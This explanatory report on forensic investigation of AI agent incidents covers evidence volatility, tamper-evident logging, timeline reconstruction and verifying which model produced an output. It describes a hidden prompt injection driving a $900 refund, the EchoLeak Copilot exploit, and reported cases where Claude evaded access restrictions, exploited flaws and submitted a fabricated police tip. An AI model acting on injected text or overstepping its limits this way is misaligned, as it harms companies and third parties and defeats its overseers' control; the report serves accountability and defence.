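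The record above contains only fingerprints of the context, so the company must store the text itself somewhere else, and it may not be doing so. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, lists the number of tokens sent to the model as a "Recommended" field in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, but lists the messages themselves as "Opt-In". A company that never turned on message recording could find out how long the refund agent's context was but couldn't read it. The refund amount could be missing too. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the entry for a call to a weather tool contains the tool's name, type and ID, but the city is in the model's output message.

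### Which evidence disappears first

Computer forensics examiners collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's memory and then its disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar "order of volatility" for AI systems, with nine layers. The table applies this order to the refund case and adds who could usually collect each layer if the company rents a hosted model.

| Evidence, most short-lived first | What it would hold | Who could usually collect it |
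|---|---|---|
| Memory of the AI chips | Intermediate values as the model generated "900" | The provider, with instruments already in place |
| Assembled context | The prompt, the message with its hidden text, the order record | The company or the provider, if either logged it |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | The refund request on its way to the tool | The company, if it was already capturing traffic |
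| Working memory of the scaffolding | The agent's position in its loop | The company, in principle |
| Request and response logs | The stored model calls | The company and the provider, if they keep logs |
| Retrieval stores | The refund policy as it stood that day | The company |
| Stored agent traces and memory | The sequence of tool calls | The company |
| Model weights | The model that wrote the refund call | The provider |
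| Training data and its history | Any examples that taught the model to follow such instructions | The provider |

By the time anyone notices the payment, the first four layers are probably gone unless the company was already saving them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence they can still reach, even if longer-lasting evidence would reveal more. The exact order depends on the company's settings. If the company deletes request logs after 30 days but rarely edits its refund policy, the logs are more urgent than the policy.

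The weights and training data last longest of all the evidence and may best explain why the model obeyed the hidden text, but they stay with the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion", meaning that the evidence best able to explain an incident is often out of reach of the party first affected. The saved context is enough to establish that the hidden text reached the model, but the company would need the provider's help to find out whether a fault in training had made the model unusually easy to manipulate.

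### What the provider, the deployer and a regulator can collect

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training records. Grey-box access covers deployment logs, prompts and configuration but not the weights or training data, and black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. In the refund case, the provider would typically have white-box access, the company grey-box access and an outside regulator black-box access. In practice, access does not always match these levels. A company that runs a downloadable model has the weights but usually not the training data, and a regulator may obtain full logs if the company cooperates.

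In the invented case of the financial assistant, the three parties reach conclusions of different strength. The provider links the assistant's behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic but cannot tell whether it came from the model or its inputs.

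These grades come from the story, not from measurement, and "high" looks generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. The provider also has an interest in the answer, and there is no standard procedure for it to disclose its evidence to the other two. A regulator should therefore ask for that evidence before the provider changes or retires the model.

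EchoLeak, the email exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned at the start, shows how little outsiders can establish from public information. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to stop a malicious input and a harmful output, but not how the scaffolding worked or which wordings of the email would succeed.

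They also could not tell whether the model had failed to separate the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had separated them and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They would also need the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences. Without those, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the fix was adequate. Public incident databases have the same gap because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

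### How a log can reveal tampering

Even a detailed record is weak evidence if the company could have edited it after the payment. Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct other data with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

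*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Suppose an employee changes "None requested" in record 9 to a manager's name. The record no longer matches its hash, *h*₉. If the employee recalculates *h*₉, then *h*₁₀ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An employee who controls the whole log can alter it and recalculate every hash. Digital signatures make this harder. The recorder signs the hashes with a secret key, which a forger would need, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But the company holds the secret key, so it could sign a rewritten log itself.

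Outside anchoring closes this gap. The recorder periodically sends its latest hash to a system the company does not control, such as a timestamping service, a public transparency log or a blockchain. If the company later rewrites its own log, the new hashes will not match the outside copy. The recorder shares only the hash, so this reveals nothing about customers.

Recorders often anchor records in batches. They combine the hashes of a batch in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that the refund record was in a batch of 100, the company only needs to disclose that record and about seven hashes. A proof for a log of 80 million events is only about 3 KB, according to earlier research that *Right to History* (2026) cites.

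Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final record, which has no later record to expose a change. Merkle batches detected them at all ten. Only anchoring detected a fork, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people.

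Anchoring cannot protect records that the recorder has not yet anchored. If the recorder logs one event per second and anchors events in batches of 100, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history unnoticed.

A timestamp can also be intact but untrustworthy. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that anyone can create a timestamping certificate and sign whatever time they like. NovaFabric therefore labels a valid timestamp "unanchored" unless it traces back to an authority that the person checking it has chosen to trust.

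### What a sealed log cannot prove

All of this shows only that nobody changed the records later, not that they were complete or accurate when the software wrote them.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's scaffolding omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others. The log's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

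Software can unintentionally leave gaps in records. SWE-agent, a widely used research system for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs with one model, and each of those 19 records looked complete.

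Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give a short proof that better seals cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every refund above $200, and an auditor can read only the company's own sealed log. The claim may be true, or the agent may have made one more refund above $200 without approval, which the log omits. The log, signatures and anchors are identical in both cases, so any rule for interpreting them must give the same verdict. Since a verdict of either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of the cases, the auditor can only answer that the log does not settle the claim.

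To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record, such as the payment processor's, that the company's agent team does not write and that would include the extra refund. The proof assumes that this record is accurate.

Disproving the claim takes less evidence. One $900 payment in the processor's records and a complete approvals log with no matching entry would be enough, even if all other records were missing. But if the company had lost the approvals log for that hour, the auditor could not conclude that nobody approved the refund. Yue Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate failing.

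An agent's own record of an approval has the same weakness. Yue Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm whose policy requires a user-approved permission, issued by a separate server, for every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the server had no matching permission, so the email violated the policy. If the refund agent's log contained "manager approved", an investigator would likewise have to look for the approval in a system the agent could not write to.

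### Two recorder designs

Agent Flight Recorder and the system that Dai and colleagues built guard against different failures. Agent Flight Recorder intercepts each tool call, writes the eight fields, chains and batches the records, and anchors each batch on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. An action that bypasses the recorder will not appear in the log.

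In their tests, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 for a plain log. Preparing the anchor at the end of each batch took up to about 30 milliseconds. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of the events were artificial, but the pattern was similar for 38 events from a real coding agent. The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search for guardrail checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while searching the right field returned just the relevant one.

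Dai and colleagues keep a second record, or ledger, outside the scaffolding. It covers two things the scaffolding has to do, exchanging messages with the model and acting on the computer. A program then compares the ledger with the agent's own log, identifying entries found only in the ledger as omissions from the log and those found only in the log as inventions or alterations.

With the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After the researchers extended the list of exemptions, it flagged only one unaltered record.

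Reading the log alone was much less reliable. On a separate set of 115 altered records, two AI models each detected 49% of the alterations. A third model detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37%.

The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checks, and took 2.78 times as much in the format the researchers used. It also depends on an honest operator, since whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. To test for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger.

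Their agents worked on programming tasks for at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to customer service. But the principle does, and the refund company's payment processor already keeps its own records of the step that lost the money. Agent Flight Recorder would make it hard to insert an approval afterwards, while comparing the agent's log with the processor's records would expose a refund that the log left out. A company can use both methods, as Dai and colleagues do when they seal their ledger with a hash chain and outside timestamps. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

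Computing time is not a good reason for this. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and seals the record. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recording is 93 times slower than adding entries to an unprotected list but still handles about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. A single call to a model takes far longer than the delay either system adds.

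Companies also have to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that, by default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue and notes the dropped records in a file that the seal also covers. That seems sensible for an agent that only answers questions. For payments, a company might prefer a refund tool that rejects any request it cannot log.

### Privacy and retention

Storing a log's content is harder to justify than sealing the log, because the context that could prove the hidden text reached the model also contains the customer's name, the order and anything else the customer wrote. NovaFabric stores the full text of model requests and responses at every setting, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that its scanner for secrets misses passwords and personal data in general.

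A company can keep less by logging hashes instead of content, as *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests for the parameters and outputs of tool calls. *Mandato* (2026) does this for sensitive values, which a company can disclose later if it needs to. But a hash can only confirm a text that someone still has, so if nobody kept the customer's message, its hash will not help an investigator find the hidden instructions. Hashing alone also may not hide a short value, because anyone could hash every amount up to $1,000 and see which one matches, unless the recorder mixes in a secret random value.

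Encryption is more useful for an investigation. Agent Flight Recorder derives a separate key for each event, so the company can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest closed. When the retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* (2026) clears the encrypted content but keeps the log's rows, and the chain can still be verified. A company can also make content unreadable by destroying the keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this counts as erasure under European privacy law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

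Providers set their own limits on how long they keep data. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which they stored nothing by default unless the law required it. These terms change, so an investigator needs the contract that applied on the day of the incident.

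A zero-retention contract limits what the provider keeps, but the refund company could still store its own copy of the context and tool calls. It would have more reason to, because the provider would have no copy to check against.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins. They suggest a longer initial period for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. Some companies will also be legally required to keep logs. In the EU, this requirement begins to apply to high-risk systems in December 2027. Once an incident comes to light, the company should suspend automatic deletion. NovaFabric has a "legal hold" that blocks both routine deletion and the erasure of personal data.

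A company can test its records before anything goes wrong. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes that a team regularly pick one recent case and try to reconstruct it within a set time, perhaps 72 hours to start. The file should show what happened, which model, instructions and settings were in force, where the important inputs came from, and who was responsible for reviewing the outcome. Bouzoukas would treat an incomplete file as a gap to fix rather than as proof of wrongdoing. If the refund company had tried this with any earlier refund above $200, someone would have had to look for the approval and might have noticed that the tool never required one.

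## Rebuilding the sequence of events

Records of the refund are spread across the agent's trace, the order database, the company's mail server and the payment processor. An investigator can use them to reconstruct the sequence of events by starting with the payment, which nobody disputes, and working back to the customer's message.

### From the payment back to the message

The investigator first uses records from a system outside the agent to establish what harm occurred. Suppose the payment processor's records show that a $900 refund for order 58213 left the company's account only once, at 14:02:33 UTC. The agent's own log is a poor substitute for these records, even if nobody has altered it. If the connection drops after the processor pays but before it replies, the log will contain an error for a refund that went through. The agent may then retry the refund and pay twice.

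Next, the investigator matches the payment to a tool call, using the order number, amount and time, or preferably an identifier that both systems recorded. The trace has a call for $900 on order 58213 at 14:02:31, two seconds before the payment. The two clocks may be out of sync, so the investigator compares them on a few undisputed refunds. If no call matches, the trace may be incomplete, or someone may have used the refund tool's credentials directly, in which case the agent was not involved in the loss.

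Investigators then have to pair each tool call with its result. The order of entries in the file is not enough to do this, because some agents have several calls open at once. The results can also explain behaviour that looks like bad judgement. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that usually bases its advice on a customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup. Someone who read only the calls would think the agent had asked for the history and ignored it. In the refund case, the lookup worked and returned an order with a refundable balance of $900.

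Once the investigator has paired the calls with their results, they can rebuild the model's context before each decision. Before the refund call, the context contained version 14 of the prompt, the customer's message with its hidden text, and the order record. Information that arrived later, or that the company had but the model never received, cannot have influenced the decision. If another department had a fraud warning about this customer in a database the agent could not query, the warning would matter to a review of the company's systems but could not help explain the model's choice.

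The investigator also traces each instruction and important detail to its source. The hidden text in the customer's message called for a full refund but gave no amount. The figure of 900 came from the order record in the company's database, and the $200 rule came from the company's prompt. The refund call therefore combined the hidden instruction with the company's own data and broke the company's rule. This shows where the full refund could have come from, but not whether the hidden text caused it. Investigators test that by rerunning the case with changes.

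Finally, the investigator marks the gaps. In this version of the case, the company stored the full context and the provider returned the model's reasoning only in encrypted form.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence | Gap or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:12 | The customer's message arrives | Mail server; stored context | The customer may not have written the hidden text |
| 14:02:18 | The agent looks up order 58213 | Tool call paired with its result; database access log | None |
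| Between 14:02:18 and 14:02:31 | The agent decides on a full refund | None directly | Inferred from the next tool call; the company cannot read the reasoning |
| 14:02:31 | The agent calls the refund tool for $900 | Tool call | None |
| 14:02:33 | The processor pays $900 | Processor's records; the tool's "success" result | The clocks may differ slightly |
| 14:02:37 | The agent confirms the refund | Model output; mail server | None |
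| Any time before 14:02:33 | No approval | No entry in the approvals system, which has a complete log for that day | Someone may have approved it by phone or in person |

No system recorded the decision, so the timeline gives a range of times for it. An exact time would suggest evidence that does not exist.

### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Companies rarely have such neat records, and an investigator may not know in advance where an agent keeps them. When Gruber and Hilgert studied the OpenClaw assistant, they first read its source code to learn where it might store data. They then compared disk images to find the files that each action had created, deleted, renamed, changed or given a new timestamp. After filtering out the operating system's background changes, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

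The resulting catalogue lets an examiner go straight to the relevant files on another machine. Gruber and Hilgert sorted the artifacts, the traces that software leaves behind, into five kinds. The table also shows what would correspond to them in the refund case.

| Kind of artifact | Examples in OpenClaw | Equivalent in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text or summaries in the transcripts | Any reasoning summary from the provider |
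| Identity and configuration | Model settings, permissions, files that define the assistant's persona | The prompt, the model settings and the refund tool's permissions |
| Knowledge | Daily notes, long-term memory, a profile of the user | The refund policy and any notes on past customers |
| Communication | Messages from Telegram or WhatsApp, uploaded files | The customer's message and the confirmation |
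| Actions and effects | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs and their history | The order lookup and the $900 refund |

Session transcripts are the richest source. They contain direct evidence of three of the five kinds (reasoning, communication and actions) and indirect evidence of the other two. Every tool call has a unique identifier that also appears in its result, so the two are easy to match. The result also includes a time and an error flag. Transcripts are hard to lose by accident, because when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index and adds ".deleted" and the time to the file's name, but leaves the contents on the disk.

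Other traces disappear quickly. OpenClaw deletes running logs more than 24 hours old the next time it starts or someone changes the logging settings. It may also remove each entry in its list of tasks delegated to subagents (temporary helper agents) about an hour after creating it. An examiner who arrives two days later might find a complete transcript but no log to compare it with.

To see whether the five kinds would suit other systems, Gruber and Hilgert compared them with published lists of artifacts from the ChatGPT mobile app and from AutoGen. Every AI-specific artifact in those lists fitted one of the five. The test covered only three systems, however, and relied on earlier papers for two of them. The comparison also showed that the AutoGen investigators had recovered no structured records of tool calls and no reasoning traces. This was partly because newer versions of AutoGen had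 dropped a logging feature, and partly because the investigators had not considered these as types of evidence, which a checklist would have prompted them to do.

Gruber and Hilgert fixed every setting they controlled, but OpenClaw still behaved differently between runs. The configuration files, stored credentials and folder layout stayed the same, while the assistant's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied. When they asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a text file of tasks that it checks periodically.

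An examiner who knows that OpenClaw can store reminders as scheduled jobs, but finds no such job, might wrongly conclude that the user never asked for a reminder. Reading the transcript would correct that mistake. When traces depend on the model's choices, investigators have to list the different ways an agent could have carried out a request and check all of them before treating a missing trace as evidence.

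Gruber and Hilgert examine the evidence in a different order from the one used for the refund. They establish the agent's configuration, then what information it had, whom it communicated with and what it did, and only then look for the origin of each action. That order suits an examiner who receives a computer without knowing what the agent on it has done. When the loss is already known, starting from it is quicker and relies less on the agent's own records.

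### Why investigators often have to infer the context

OpenClaw's choice between the two reminder methods depended on the context it gave the model, but OpenClaw does not store that context as the model received it. It rebuilds the text for each call from its settings, memory files, list of tools and conversation, all of which can change between an incident and the investigation.

An examiner can date some of the pieces. OpenClaw keeps backups of its main settings file, and the latest backup from before the incident approximates the settings at the time. If the agent read or edited a memory file with its own tools, the transcript contains the text it read or wrote. The running logs list the tools the model could use, but the examiner has to match each list to a session by time, and has about a day to do it.

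These methods do not always show what the model saw. A user can change a memory file in a text editor, and the transcript will not record the change. A report that lists the files OpenClaw inserted into the prompt may be missing or describe only the most recent state. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces earlier conversation with a summary to save space. The full conversation may still be on the disk, but after that point the model was working from the summary. An instruction such as "never delete anything without asking" could therefore be in the transcript but not in the context when the agent deleted a file.

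If the refund company controls its scaffolding, it could rebuild the assembled context even if it had not stored it. It would run the customer's message, the order record and version 14 of the prompt through version 3.2 of the scaffolding code. If the log contains a fingerprint of the original context, the company can compare it with the fingerprint of the rebuilt one. A match would show that the two contexts are identical. Without a match, the rebuilt context is only a hypothesis, though the difference may be as small as a changed date in the prompt. A logged token count is a weaker check because many different texts have the same length.

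### Classifying actions by their origin

Once they have a sequence, Gruber and Hilgert trace each significant action back through the transcript to whatever prompted it, such as a user's message, an entry in memory or a scheduled job. They then place the action in one of four classes:

- Instructed: the user directly asked for the action.
- Interpreted: the agent derived the action from an ambiguous instruction.
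- Self-initiated: the agent started the action on its own.
- Indeterminate: the evidence does not settle where the action came from.

Some records can mislead investigators about whether a human requested an action. When OpenClaw delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript gives the parent agent's instructions the role "user". Someone reading that file alone could think that a human had ordered the action. A scheduled job can seem to have been requested by nobody, because it runs with no recent message, although the user may have set it up weeks earlier. The reasoning trace may identify the message that the agent was responding to, but a model's account of its own reasons needs separate checking.

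The scheme fits a personal assistant with one owner better than it fits the refund agent. The $900 payment counts as instructed because the hidden text in the customer's message directly asked for a full refund. But the company also gave the agent instructions, and it had forbidden refunds of that size without approval, a rule the customer had no authority to waive. An investigator of a customer service agent would also have to record who gave the instruction and whether that person had the authority to give it. The order lookup seems to be an interpreted action, since a refund request implies that someone has to find the order.

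"Indeterminate" is a useful class because the other three tend to shift blame. If the company's trace did not include the customer's message, the source of the instruction would be unknown, but the company would be tempted to call the refund self-initiated and complain to the model's provider.

### Anthropic's October 2026 investigation

Investigations of this kind became public in 2026, when AI companies began to search their test records for actions that had reached the outside world. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 recorded test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). SecurityWeek later reported a fourth, which the first review had missed.

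On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described another group of cases, which the company considers significantly less severe. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In others, it got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

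The case with the most public detail is a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had given a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude wrote in the form, "I may have information regarding this case." Claude also said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

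Tracing each detail to its source, as in the refund case, shows what Claude invented. The street was on the page, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the page did not describe a perpetrator. Claude had not seen anyone near the street either, so it invented the description.

The origin of the action is harder to classify. Anthropic's staff had asked for example tasks on webpages, so the submission was in a sense an interpretation of their request, but they had not chosen the task, the page or the wording. Their instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted by ABC News. An investigator might fairly classify the decision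 to use the form as interpreted and the false story in it as self-initiated.

This also makes the tip unlike most of the other cases in the report, which Anthropic attributes to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Claude apparently had no restriction to work around on the police site, because the form was open to anyone and the instructions did not forbid using it.

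### Why the tip took so long to come to light

Claude submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the incident on September 28, and it notified them on October 7. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the incident and another nine to notify the police, 81 days in total.

The evidence had been available almost from the start, since Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The logging had worked, but Anthropic took a long time to find the relevant entry among a great many others. A check for actions that Claude's instructions prohibited could easily have missed this one, since submitting a form was not among them. The run may even have looked like a success, because the assignment was to think of a task and complete it.

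The police did not raise an alarm. They say that the website flagged the tip as spam and that it never reached homicide investigators. If a detective had tried to follow it up, the police might have discovered much sooner that something was wrong, but they would have wasted effort, which is what makes a false tip harmful. A company that waits for complaints will miss the actions that other people's filters catch.

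Despite the spam filter's role, the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and said that Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards so that its systems do not affect the city's without the city's knowledge. They also pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. The criticism seems fair. Only Anthropic had a record identifying the sender, so nobody else could have found the tip and recognised it as a model's work.

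Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny quotes the company. Anthropic also says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### Checking an operator's account against outside records

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic notified the police, they searched the website's tip records, found the submission and confirmed that it was marked as spam and had never been forwarded. Anthropic's own trace could show that Claude submitted the form, but the police department's records were needed to establish whether the tip was forwarded and who read it. Anthropic's assessment that the impact was minimal therefore depended, in this case, on evidence from outside the company.

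The police records were incomplete too. They contained the tip but nothing to show that an AI model had written it, and the police did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them. An investigator needs both sets of records and a way to match them, such as the text of the tip, the page and the time. The time the police gave was local, so a log kept in UTC would record the same submission at 03:27 on July 19, and a search of that log for July 18 would miss it.

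Outside records can also settle disagreements between second-hand accounts. Novaknown reports that the tip went into police records and only the notification email went to spam, while Fortune and ABC News report that the tip was marked as spam. A tip stored normally would have come closer to doing harm, because an officer browsing the records might have read it. The website's database and the mail server's log should show which account is right.

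A second record is more useful when someone other than the agent's operator keeps it. OpenClaw writes its tool calls to both the session transcript and the running log, and Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a call that appears only in the log may be a sign of tampering. This is a sensible check, but the same program writes both files to the same computer. A person with access to one could probably edit the other, and a fault in OpenClaw could leave the same action out of both. A website's server log or a bank's payment record is better evidence because the agent's operator cannot change it.

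For most of the October cases, outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's account with an affected party's. Anthropic chose not to name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but they limit the comparison to cases like the Philadelphia tip, where the affected party has spoken publicly.

Anthropic published the transcript of one of the more serious incidents so that others could build on its analysis, and it commissioned METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate these incidents. SecurityWeek reports that METR received wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Reviewers with that access can find incidents that Anthropic overlooked and dispute its reading of the ones it found. But if the software failed to record an action, they would need the logs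 of the website where Claude performed it.

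## Checking which model and settings produced an output

The refund company's log records the name of the model that handled the customer's message. Before investigators rerun the case or blame that model, they need to know whether the name is right and whether the recorded settings were the ones used. Both are hard to check from outside the provider.

### Why a version name is weak evidence

When a company uses a hosted model, its log usually contains either the model name it requested or the one the provider sent back. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which proposes a way to test hosted models against trusted copies, treats such names as claims rather than attestations, meaning evidence that an outsider could verify. Requests may also pass through other companies before they reach the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a market in which resellers and aggregators route requests among dozens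 of deployments, and the customer sees only a model name and the text of the response.

A provider can save money by changing what it runs under the same model name. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists options including switching to a smaller model when servers are busy, skipping layers, shortening the context, cutting the reasoning budget and reusing an old answer to a similar request. Another is quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter but makes the model less precise. Song argues that nobody can detect occasional use of these methods from the visible text alone.

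*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary operations can change what a model's name refers to, even while the provider believes it is serving the same model throughout. Differences between companies that serve the same open model can also be large. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. The measure was coarse, but the refund company lost its money through a tool call, so an investigator could not ignore a gap of that size.

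Recorded settings can also be misleading. According to Google documentation cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Gemini models from 3.6 Flash onward ignore the temperature setting and two other sampling controls. A log could correctly show that a company requested a temperature of zero even though the provider never applied it.

### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

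In early August 2025, some users of Claude began reporting that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. Customers requested the same models by the same names throughout.

On August 5, Anthropic's systems began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer contexts. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to stay there, while other users noticed nothing.

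The most visible symptoms came from a misconfiguration on August 25 that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. People who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug was the hardest to pin down. New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, and could drop the most probable token. The errors depended on the batch size, which operations had run just before, and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but removed the new code from that model as a precaution. An investigator who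 reran a suspicious Sonnet 4 request and got a normal answer could not have ruled the bug out on that basis.

Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August. Its standard tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. In an incident report on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told customers on September 12 that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. Five days later it marked the incident as resolved, although the routing fix had not yet reached all customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud.

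If the refund agent had been running on Sonnet 4 on August 31, the company's log would have shown the same model name whether the request reached the right server or the wrong one. Only Anthropic's routing records could have shown which server handled it. A test of the agent in October would have run on the repaired service. An investigator therefore needs to ask the provider which model version and servers handled the request, and with what software and configuration. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list model-version attestation among the gaps in AI forensics, because a provider's unannounced updates can make an outsider's findings impossible to reproduce.

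### Recomputing the model's probabilities

Someone who holds the model's weights does not have to rely on the name. They can test the recorded output against the model by recomputation:

1. Load the weights and, if possible, the same serving software.
2. Join the recorded context and the recorded output into one sequence of tokens.
3. Pass the whole sequence through the model once, without generating anything.
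4. At each position in the output, read off the probability of every possible next token and compare these with the token in the record.

One pass is enough because every token is already known, so the model can process all the positions in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast as generation.

In the refund case, the most interesting position is where the model began to write a call to the refund tool. If recomputation gave that call a probability of 70%, the payment was a likely result of the context. If it gave 1%, the investigator would have to consider an unlucky draw, a serving bug, a different model or a false record.

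The calculation requires the exact tokens, but the same characters can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, and providers add their own formatting around each message. The reasoning trace is a bigger obstacle. If the agent had already written "refund the order in full" in its reasoning, the probability of "900" might be close to 100%, but without those words it might be far lower. So only the provider could do the calculation properly, and only if it had kept the full reasoning.

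Investigators who have the model's weights and the tokens from a run can recalculate the internal values that were lost, apart from small rounding differences. Working out what those values mean is much harder and requires interpretability research.

### How Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens

An investigator who recomputes an output learns how probable each token was. If they also have the random seed, they can check which token the model should have picked. Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to build Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference).

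Most serving programs, including vLLM, pick tokens with the Gumbel-Max trick. They add a random number *g* to the raw score *z* of each possible token, scaled by the temperature *T*, and take the token with the highest total:

*t* = argmaxᵢ (*z*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ)

The random numbers come from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same numbers, add them to the recomputed scores and see which token wins. The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the total of the verifier's winner, *v*, and the total of the token in the record, *r*:

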